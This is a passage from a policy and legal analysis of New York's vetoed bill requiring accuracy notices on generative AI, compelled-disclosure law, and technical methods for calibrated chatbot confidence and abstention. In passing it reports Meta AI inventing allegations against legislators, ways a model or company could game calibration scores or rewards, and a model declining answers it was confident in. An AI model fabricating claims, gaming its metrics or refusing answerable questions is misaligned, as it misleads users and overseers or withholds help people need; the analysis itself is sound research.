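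Meta AI also made up allegations against State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly Member Clyde Vanel, who led the committees that consider AI legislation. They introduced the first version of the bill that May. Vanel's staff had checked eight common chatbots and found that only half warned users consistently, according to City & State's *Bill to add AI disclaimers appears ready to pass this session* (2024).

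A Meta spokesman said in City & State's *State AG demands answers about Meta AI chatbot’s false accusations* (2024) that the company already warned users that responses "may be inaccurate or inappropriate". The sponsors put almost the same phrase in their bill, so it might have changed little at the company that prompted it. A warning would also have done little for the lawmakers' reputations. The bill offered more to people who used the chatbots without a consistent warning.

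The Senate passed the 2024 bill, but the legislature adjourned before the Assembly voted on it, according to Byte Back's *Analyzing New York's Generative AI Warnings Bill*. Gonzalez and Vanel tried again in January 2025. The Senate approved their text 60 to 1 in March, and the Assembly then rewrote it. The table compares the original, *Warnings on generative artificial intelligence systems* (New York State Assembly, 2025), with the final version, *Notices on generative artificial intelligence systems* (New York State Assembly, 2025).

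| | Original, January 2025 | Final, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI system whose main function is to generate content | Self-supervised models that generate synthetic content, such as text, images, video or audio |
| What users must see | A "warning" | A "notice" |
| Message | Outputs may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate" | Outputs may be inaccurate |
| Presentation | Conspicuous, and designed to inform users consistently | Clear and conspicuous |
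| Maximum penalty | $25 per user or $100,000, whichever is less, for each year | $1,000 per violation, with no overall limit |

Dropping "inappropriate" made the notice easier to defend, because people can check whether an answer is accurate, while appropriateness is often a matter of taste. Changing "warning" to "notice" softened the tone but didn't change what a company had to do.

The Assembly passed the final version on January 28, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3411* (2025). The Senate passed it on March 9 by 57 votes to 2. Nobody debated the bill in the Senate, and the whole sitting took 14 minutes, according to the official transcript, the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2026).

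### What the final bill required

The bill applied to the "owner, licensee or operator" of a generative AI system. If a bank licensed a model from OpenAI and ran it as a chatbot on its website, both companies might have been responsible, and legislators did not say whether one notice would be enough for both. The law firm Alston & Bird advised businesses to settle the matter in their contracts. It also pointed out that the bill did not distinguish between consumer and business products. A law firm's drafting tool would have needed a notice even if only the firm's own lawyers used it.

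The bill would have required the company to put the notice on the system's user interface, but let it choose the wording. ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes would probably have complied. DeepSeek's original notice, "AI-generated, for reference only", would probably have failed because it doesn't mention inaccuracy. xAI would have had to change Grok, which has a warning in its terms but none on the screen where people type, according to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*.

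The legislators did not define "clearly and conspicuously" or specify how large the notice must be or how often it must appear. Vanel had said in 2024 that he expected regulations to settle such details, but the final bill did not require any agency to write them. It also did not name an enforcer and, according to Alston & Bird, gave private individuals no right to sue.

Under the final bill, a company that failed to provide the notice would have faced a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, with each user counted separately. A company that ran a homework chatbot for 2,000 students in New York and omitted the notice for a year would have owed at most $50,000 (2,000 × $25) under the original bill. Under the final bill, the maximum would have been $2 million (2,000 × $1,000) if each student counted once.

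It might be far more, because the bill made each user a separate violation "for each instance" without defining an instance. If every session counted and each student logged in 50 times, the maximum would be $100 million. A judge would be unlikely to impose anything like that on a tutoring company, but its lawyers could not rule it out from the text. For a chatbot with a million users in the state, the maximum would have risen from $100,000 a year to at least $1 billion. The Assembly had made the notice milder and the potential penalty much harsher. (The law firm behind Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* says the original penalty was the higher one, at $25,000, but the original text says $25 per user.)

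### The veto and the arguments over it

Hochul vetoed the bill on November 20, 2026. She said she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but objected to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that required notices on all generative systems "regardless of context". The bill would have covered artistic and expressive content not meant to be factual, and she thought this might create constitutional and practical problems. Campbell reports that Netflix, the Motion Picture Association, and trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied her on the bill.

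Her objection fits the case of an illustrator who asks for a picture of a dragon and learns nothing from a notice that it may be inaccurate. But the burden would have been small, because the bill put the notice on the tool and not on what people made with it. A film studio's artists would have seen the notice while they worked, but it would not have appeared in the finished film.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had asked for the veto in August. In part of its letter, CCIA (2026), the group criticized words that the Assembly had removed more than a year earlier, including "consistently" and "inappropriate". The official summary on the New York State Senate's page for the bill, *Assembly Bill A3411B* (2025), may have contributed to this mistake, since it still listed a requirement that the notice "consistently apprise" users.

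Other objections did apply to the final bill. CCIA complained that "conspicuously" and "instance" were undefined, and asked how a voice-only system could "display" anything. It also warned of alert fatigue, in which people stop noticing a warning they see too often. Fixed notices do have this weakness, but the final bill did not require one with every answer. NetChoice, another trade group, had opposed an earlier version as vague, overbroad and constitutionally doubtful.

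Vanel replied that he had worked with the industry on language "flexible enough to accommodate different types of platforms". That flexibility also left companies unsure what would comply, and the uncertainty matters more when the penalty has no limit. Vanel told Campbell he hoped he and the governor agreed that some disclosure was important and differed only over how to do it.

A compromise is plausible, because Hochul does not always reject a bill whose wording she dislikes. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports that she had just signed at least five other bills after legislators promised to amend them the following year. Days after the veto, she signed a ban on AI chatbot toys and said AI regulation would be a key topic of her next annual address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

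### When the government may make a company speak

The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak. US courts generally disfavour laws that force people to say things, but they are more willing to allow rules that require businesses to disclose information when selling something. Congressional Digest's *Regulating Commercial Speech* (2026) describes these rules as being in "an uneasy and shifting space".

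The leading case, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He did not mention that they might still owe the costs of the lawsuit, and many people would not have known the difference between fees and costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to discipline him for the omission. It reasoned that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the service. A state may therefore require such a disclosure if it is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

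In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court limited that allowance. California had ordered licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court held that Zauderer did not apply, since the notice concerned somebody else's services and abortion was a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed centres to disclose that they had no licence. Although that was a plain fact about the centres themselves, the Court thought the requirement too burdensome, since the state had shown only a hypothetical harm and the 29-word notice had to appear in as many as 13 languages.

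The legal publication Lawfare explains that judges had usually reviewed factual disclosure requirements leniently, and that NIFLA gave companies a new way to challenge them by arguing that a disclosure is not "uncontroversial". But the Court said it was not questioning purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

The Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) decision left that exception in place. A counsellor had challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, and Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) explains that rules that restrict talk therapy based on a counsellor's viewpoint must now pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The official summary, written by the Court's reporter of decisions and not part of the opinion, lists factual, noncontroversial disclosure in commercial speech as a recognised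 exception that did not apply to Colorado's law. It also repeats an older principle that states cannot limit constitutional rights "by mere labels", so New York could not have avoided review by calling its warning a notice.

### "Outputs may be inaccurate"

For an ordinary chatbot, New York's notice looks like the kind of statement Zauderer permits. It states a fact about the company's own product, and it is hard to call controversial when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all tell their users much the same thing. CCIA argued that courts allow compulsory warnings only where the science is "absolute and incontrovertible", as with cigarettes, and that this was not such a case. That test is stricter than Zauderer's, but the notice might pass it too, since nobody claims that language models are always right.

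New York could also show that the harm is real by pointing to the invented allegations and the measured errors in chatbots' voting advice. One short line on a screen is a much lighter burden than a 29-word notice in 13 languages.

A federal court has already upheld a similar New York law. The Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires sellers that use a customer's personal data to set a price to state, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The judge, quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), reasoned that this statement is "necessarily accurate" because the law applies only to sellers who set prices that way. The retailers challenging the law appealed, and EPIC (2026), the privacy group that had wanted a warning from DoNotPay, filed a brief supporting the law in February 2026.

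The 2026 bill lacked that close fit between the statement and the companies required to make it. The warning "may be inaccurate" is true and useful for a program that answers tax questions, but it has little meaning for one that composes music, and a judge could ask what deception it prevents there. A company could also argue that Zauderer does not apply because its chatbot's answers are protected expression, not advertising. The state would reply that the notice describes the product and does not change the answers. That reply is persuasive for a chatbot sold as a source of information but weaker for a tool that helps people write novels.

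The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, would limit the exception further. In a brief in a Texas case, WLF (2026) argued that a compelled statement is controversial if it works against the sale the company proposes. By that standard, the disclosure required of Zauderer would itself be suspect, since a warning about costs made his offer less attractive. In an earlier article, WLF (2025) argued more narrowly that states should be able to compel disclosures only to prevent deception or confusion, though it acknowledged that many federal appeals courts allow other purposes.

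If the Supreme Court adopted that limit, New York would have to show that a chatbot without a notice misleads people. The state would again be arguing over an implied claim, which the bill had seemed to make unnecessary. Its task might still be easier than the FTC's in a deception case, because it would be justifying a rule for a whole industry rather than proving what one company's customers believed.

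### A required error rate

If New York instead required each company to display how often its chatbot is wrong, users would learn more than they would from a general notice, but the number would be much easier to challenge in court.

An error rate is factual only for the test that produced it, and the studies of election answers described above reached very different figures. A company forced to display the highest figure could argue that it was literally true but misleading about everyday use. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it rejected a compulsory cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. One international agency had classed the chemical as a probable carcinogen, but most regulators disagreed. The judge in the pricing case noted that the Second Circuit, which covers New York, has no similar precedent.

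A state could reduce the risk by prescribing the test, as the federal government does for cars' fuel economy. The notice might say that this version of the chatbot answered 12% of a standard set of voting questions incorrectly in September. A company could not call that figure an opinion. But the state would need a test that experts broadly accept, and the three advocacy groups that wrote to the FTC doubted that benchmarks were ready for this use. Repeating the test for every new model would also be a heavier burden than displaying one fixed sentence.

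MediaPost's *Tech Group Fights Colorado Law Mandating Social Media Warnings* reports that NetChoice challenged a Colorado law requiring platforms to warn minors about social media's effects on their health, which the group called "highly controversial". A required warning that gives an error rate measured by a fixed test would be easier to defend than a general statement that chatbots are unsafe or bad for people's judgement.

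### Compelled warnings in the EU

EU law also protects companies' freedom of expression and their freedom to conduct a business. European judges ask whether a restriction serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate, but they do not require a compulsory warning to be "uncontroversial". In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice upheld health warnings covering 65% of the front and back of cigarette packs. That court would be unlikely to strike down a one-line warning under a chat box, though a chatbot company could reasonably object to a warning that filled most of the screen.

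Italy obtained its notices from DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI without a new statute, because AGCM could treat a missing warning as a possible misleading omission. A member state would find it harder to copy New York's bill, because the directive on unfair practices generally bars stricter national rules in that field. The EU itself could require companies to disclose an error rate if it showed that the figure was suitable for informing people and that a less restrictive measure would not be enough. A company could not defeat the rule merely by showing that experts disagreed about the best test.

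### Other disclosure laws, and a narrower bill

The closest enacted rule is in the EU's AI Act, which will require an accuracy statement for high-risk systems. These do not normally include ordinary chatbots. In May 2024 City & State, citing Bloomberg Government, reported that New York would be the first US state with a law like the one Vanel and Gonzalez proposed.

Most other AI disclosure laws do not address accuracy. Alston & Bird lists recent New York laws on personalised pricing, AI companions, mental health warnings on social media, and synthetic performers in advertisements. In California, clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must disclose this and explain how to reach a human. The notice is required only if no licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

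New York could limit its next bill in a similar way, to chatbots and search tools that companies offer to the public for answering questions. Coverage should depend on the product's purpose rather than each response, because the same chatbot may write a poem and then give advice about a medicine. Such a bill would exclude music generators, film studios' effects software and tools that businesses use internally.

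The legislators could also supply a warning that is certain to comply, such as "This chatbot can give false answers. Check anything important." They could borrow the placement rule from the pricing law, which requires a disclosure to be near the price, in the same medium, and in wording that the average consumer can easily see and understand. A voice assistant could then say the warning once at the start of a session. The bill should make one company responsible for each product, name an enforcer and limit the total penalty, perhaps with penalties applying only after the company has had time to add a missing warning.

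A law requiring accuracy warnings should also state that displaying the warning is no defence to a charge of deception. Otherwise, a company whose advertising suggested that errors were rare could argue that it had shown users the warning New York required.

A bill this narrow would survive a constitutional challenge more easily, but it would change less. ChatGPT and Claude already have such notices, so it would mainly affect Grok and smaller products that display no on-screen notice.

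## Whether AI products can state how sure they are of each answer

A regulator could require AI products to show how likely each answer is to be right, such as "30% likely to be right" beside a tax deadline, instead of the same notice under every answer. Users would then know which answers to check, provided the percentages were accurate. Companies can produce these percentages in several ways. In tests, the best models give fairly accurate percentages on short questions, but often give ones that are far too high on harder work.

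A displayed percentage would also simplify the legal dispute, because it is an express claim. The FTC would not have to show that a fluent answer implied anything about reliability. It could compare the percentages with the results, and the company would need evidence for the percentages before displaying them. A European court could require the company to prove that they are accurate under Article 12. A company that displays percentages takes on a legal risk that a competitor avoids by leaving them out, so companies have little reason to display them voluntarily.

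### Checking stated confidence against results

One wrong answer given at 80% confidence does not show that a product misstates its confidence, because a fifth of such answers should be wrong. An auditor has to collect many answers, sort them into confidence bands, and compare the stated confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. Calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

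Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence, and 650 are right. Its accuracy is 65%, so the gap is 15 percentage points. It gives another 3,000 answers at 95% confidence, of which 2,790, or 93%, are right. The gap there is 2 points, and the calibration error for all 4,000 answers is

(1,000 × 15 + 3,000 × 2) / 4,000 = 5.25 points

The average looks good, although users who relied on the 80% answers got 350 wrong ones when they should have expected 200.

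A company can also get a low calibration error without telling users anything useful. If a chatbot is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer, its calibration error is zero. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) notes that this trick works on all the earlier measures it considers, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that people can use it to win competitions. An auditor would therefore also check how well the stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, using the same measure as Steyvers and colleagues, on which guessing scores 50%.

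The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better. In the 80% band, each right answer scores 0.04 and each wrong one 0.64, for an average of 0.25. If the chatbot had stated 65% instead, the average would have been about 0.23.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

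The method that needs the least computation uses the probabilities the model has already calculated for each token, or fragment of text, so the company doesn't have to generate extra answers. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole wording. Developers usually adjust for length, because each additional token multiplies the total by a number below one and so lowers it. An outside auditor may not be able to see the token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested 710 working connections to models through the service OpenRouter, and only 164 (23%) returned them.

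Because these probabilities describe the wording, a model may divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" and look unsure when it isn't. It may also assign a high probability to a fluent but incorrect answer, as *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) notes. A model that reasons in writing before it answers has usually reached a conclusion by the time it writes its final answer, so the answer's probability is high whether or not the reasoning was sound. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured a calibration error of 36 points for this method. However, the same probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72% of the time, so a company could make them more useful by converting them into percentages based on past results.

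Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This adds only a few words to each answer and works with any chatbot. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Manning, 2023) reported that the percentages stated by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude were typically better calibrated than token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. But the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of the answer, so it can be plausible but wrong.

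### Agreement across repeated answers

If a witness tells a different story each time, a listener has reason to doubt all of them. Semantic entropy applies this test to a model. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), software asks a model the same question ten times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as agreement. The software then calculates

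entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is the share of answers in each group and Σ means adding up the results for all groups. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, an even split between two meanings scores 0.69, and ten different meanings score 2.30. A high score is a warning. It is not a percentage, so a company would need questions with known answers to translate it into one.

This method's ranking score averaged 79% across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 69% for a similar calculation based on wording alone. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer each question three more times. The extra answers make the method expensive. To check one answer to a short question, the company must generate about ten answers and compare them.

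The method misses errors that a model repeats consistently. *Semantic Energy* (2025) observes that language models are very good at "steadfastly" giving the same wrong response. If a chatbot had learned an outdated tax deadline from old web pages, it might give that date ten times out of ten and appear certain. The method can also raise false alarms. When a model sometimes gave the full date of a television service's launch and sometimes only the year, the software counted this as disagreement.

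### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to decide which parts of a new answer to keep. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) describes how software splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a risk score, and removes any that score above a threshold. The scores can come from any of the methods already described.

To set the threshold, the company takes answers that people have checked and works out how strict the filter must be to remove every false claim from each one. With 99 checked answers and a 90% target, it sorts the strictness levels from most lenient to strictest and uses the 90th. A new answer filtered at that level has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims.

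This guarantee holds only if the new questions resemble the checked ones, and only on average. Suppose five-sixths of questions are trivia and one-sixth are about tax. If the filtered answers are error-free 98% of the time on trivia but only 50% on tax, the average is still 90%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains that an exact guarantee for each question is impossible without strong assumptions. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), the standard method and an adaptive version both met the overall target on questions about inventions and landmarks, but only the adaptive version came close to it within each category.

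The filter removes true claims along with false ones, and at the extreme it could meet its target by leaving the answer blank. Advertising the guarantee could also mislead consumers. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), which studies a related technique, warns against presenting calibration as proof that a model "knows" the truth, or applying the results to a different population. A company that tested its filter on trivia and advertised "90% guaranteed" to patients would repeat Workado's mistake.

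### Training a model to report its confidence

Ordinary training encourages guessing, as described above, so Damani and colleagues made the model state a confidence, q, and changed the reward to

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64, but a wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01. A model that is right 65% of the time earns an average of 0.40 by always stating 80%, and about 0.42 by stating 65%. The first part of the formula keeps the model trying to be right. If developers rewarded calibration alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence.

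Damani and colleagues trained a small model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. Their method reduced its calibration error from 37 points under ordinary training to 3, while accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six sets of questions unlike those used in training, the method reduced the error from 46 points to 21, but a user who saw "90%" could still have been badly misled.

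Answers with the better confidence estimates were also longer, because the model wrote out an analysis of its own uncertainty. The average answer on the original task was 249 tokens long instead of 92. Without the analysis, it was 113 tokens long, and the calibration error was 9 points.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a small model, with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), can match the calibration of leading models, and that calibration takes much less computing power than accuracy. The FTC's proposed footnote excuses hallucinations caused by limited resources, but a company that cannot afford a more accurate model might still be able to afford one that flags its doubtful answers.

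### Results on recent models

The most encouraging recent results come from short multiple-choice questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 such questions, including one about the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. Someone guessing at random among the four choices with 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, was the worst at 0.367, so a regulator cannot assume that each new release will be better calibrated.

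Models' confidence is much less accurate at the limit of what they can do. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved mathematical problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). They excluded 13, mostly because the problems were badly stated or somebody had already solved them. The model solved nine of the remaining 87.

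| Stated confidence | Problems | Average confidence | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The calibration error was 51 points, but the model gave a solved problem a higher confidence than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. A mathematician could use the percentages to decide which problems to give the model first, but not to predict how many it would solve. The test was also harsh, because the model chose problems it rated itself likely to solve, so the list probably contained an unusual number for which its confidence was too high.

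The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, shows a similar weakness. It reports calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, with extra weight on large gaps. The most accurate model gets 54.8% of the questions right and has an error of 39 points. The second most accurate gets 46.5% right and has an error of 20 points, the lowest on the leaderboard. When the test was new, errors above 80 points were common.

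Long answers are harder because one paragraph can contain a dozen claims, some certain and others guesses. A single percentage for the paragraph would not tell the user which sentence to check. *LoVeC* (2025) trains a model to write a confidence score beside each statement, and *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains one to estimate its confidence in each claim so that software can leave out the doubtful ones. But in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), the ranking scores for individual claims were mostly between 45% and 70% for many models, at times no better than guessing. Confidence predicted the accuracy of whole lines much better than the accuracy of the separate facts within them.

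Agents, which carry out a task in many steps, are overconfident too. *Last Step Matters* (2026) asked them for their confidence halfway through long tasks. Their confidence averaged 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, and the calibration error was still 34 points. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) finds that web search makes agents severely overconfident because the retrieved information is unreliable, whereas running code gives them a definite result to check against. According to *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), calibrating an agent is also expensive because each example requires a complete run and usually a person to judge the outcome.

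### The case against mandated disclosure

Even an accurate percentage would be of little use if people ignored it. In *The Failure of Mandated Discourse*, law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) argue that laws requiring disclosure usually fail to inform people or improve their decisions, and often harm the people they are meant to help. They blame the politics that produce such laws, the incentives of the companies that must comply, and ordinary people's limited ability to use what they are told. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their later book, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "cannot be fixed" and compared it to the fine print and endless terms that everyone clicks through.

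This criticism applies well to fixed notices in chatbots. Lawmakers can require a notice at almost no cost and look as if they have acted, companies can comply without changing the product, and users soon stop noticing the notice.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that the two professors overreach and ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work. A confidence signal is more likely to work than a fixed warning because it changes with the answer. If a chatbot marks only one answer in twenty as doubtful, the user learns which answers to check. For the same reason, a car's fuel light is more useful than a permanent sticker saying that the car may run out of petrol.

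This avoids the problem of repetition, but a company would still have reasons to make its product look confident, and users might not understand the signal. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,151 people in which confidence indicators changed how much people trusted an answer, but people interpreted the indicators in diverse and ambiguous ways. Someone could read "80%" as the share of the answer that is true, or as the share of sources that agree with it. A regulator could reduce the confusion by prescribing a sentence such as "About 8 in 10 answers marked like this are right."

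### Four duties a regulator could impose

A regulator has at least four options, which differ in how easily an auditor could check them and how a company might evade them.

| Duty | What an auditor would measure | How a company could game it | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed notice | Whether users notice and understand it | Pale type or vague wording | Almost none |
| Published error rates by subject | Wrong, right and declined answers on hidden questions, for each version | Training on known test questions, or defining subjects broadly to hide weak ones | Answers stay the same, and users learn which subjects to avoid |
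| Confidence signal on each answer | The gap in every confidence band, and how well the signal separates right from wrong | Giving every answer the same percentage, or inflating the highest ones | Some clutter and delay, but users know what to check |
| Abstention below a threshold | The error rate among answers given, and the share of questions declined | Inflating the model's confidence so that it clears the threshold | Users lose right answers as well as wrong ones |

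A fixed notice is the easiest to enforce, but it gives users the least information.

Published error rates are already practical for factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* scores models separately on business, health, law, science, software, and the humanities and social sciences. When the firm compared 86 models' scores on its public and private questions in October 2026, the two differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so companies do not seem to have gained much by training on the public ones. They might try harder to game the test if the law required them to display the results. In the United States, they could also raise the free-speech objections described above against a compulsory error rate.

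A confidence signal for each answer would help users more, but companies could exploit a carelessly written rule. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, work out mathematically how a self-interested company would use a permitted calibration error. In their basic model, it overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and reports those in the middle accurately. Suppose the law allows an average error of 5 points, and a fifth of a chatbot's answers are right 70% of the time. The company could label those answers "95%", report everything else accurately, and still comply, because a 25-point error on a fifth of the answers averages 5 points overall. A limit on the error within each confidence band would prevent this, especially if the auditor tested the highest band most thoroughly.

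Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024), in *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*, propose making uncertainty estimates mandatory under the EU's AI Act. They think such estimates could help companies meet the act's requirements on accuracy, transparency and human oversight. The dilemma is that some methods, such as training five versions of a model and comparing them, add to the computing power used in training. That could push a model over the act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations and bring it under stricter rules. This is less of a problem for semantic entropy, which needs extra computing power only when the chatbot answers. A regulator could also exempt the additional training from the count.

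The proposal would be easiest to apply to short factual answers, such as a deadline, a fare or a maximum dose. Auditors can check these with little effort, and one percentage covers the whole answer. Requiring a percentage for essays or for tasks done by AI agents could do harm at present, because users might trust an official-looking number that the product has no sound basis for.

A duty to abstain does not rely on users reading anything. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) urges policymakers to work out which problems need a meaningful response and what would help. Such a duty is one possible response, but it also takes answers away from people. For example, a perfectly calibrated chatbot might receive 1,000 questions and be 95% sure of 500 answers, 80% sure of 300 and 40% sure of 200.

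| Rule | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 1,000 | 795 | 205 | 0 |
| Abstain below 75% | 800 | 715 | 85 | 80 |
| Abstain below 90% | 500 | 475 | 25 | 320 |

The first threshold removes 120 errors but also 80 right answers. Raising it to 90% removes only 60 more errors and another 240 right answers. That might be worthwhile for drug doses, so the threshold should vary with the subject, as suggested above for tax questions and film trivia.

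Real models show a similar trade-off. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 4%. It is not among the three models with the highest overall scores, which means it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. It must therefore have declined or only partly answered about half or more. The questions are deliberately difficult, so a chatbot would decline far fewer in everyday use.

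A company could not reliably comply just by telling its model to abstain when it is less than 75% confident. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested small open models and found that they barely responded to the threshold they were given. A model's decisions at different thresholds were inconsistent for up to 40% of the questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found more abstention as the threshold rose, but the model was too cautious. At a threshold of about 67%, it declined half the time even when it was 80% confident. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow a stated threshold, which an earlier method had failed to do.

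The safer design uses separate software to compare the model's confidence with the threshold and block the answer if the confidence is too low. Stricter thresholds then always mean fewer answers, although the software still depends on the accuracy of the confidence estimate. An auditor could test the chatbot without seeing inside the model, much as Kalai and colleagues suggest for benchmarks, by asking questions with known answers and checking whether it declines the ones it is likely to get wrong.

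The auditor would also have to count the questions the chatbot declines. Otherwise a company could meet a strict error limit on medical questions by refusing nearly all of them. A user who needed to know whether two medicines were safe together would then get no answer, even when the model could give one with very high confidence.
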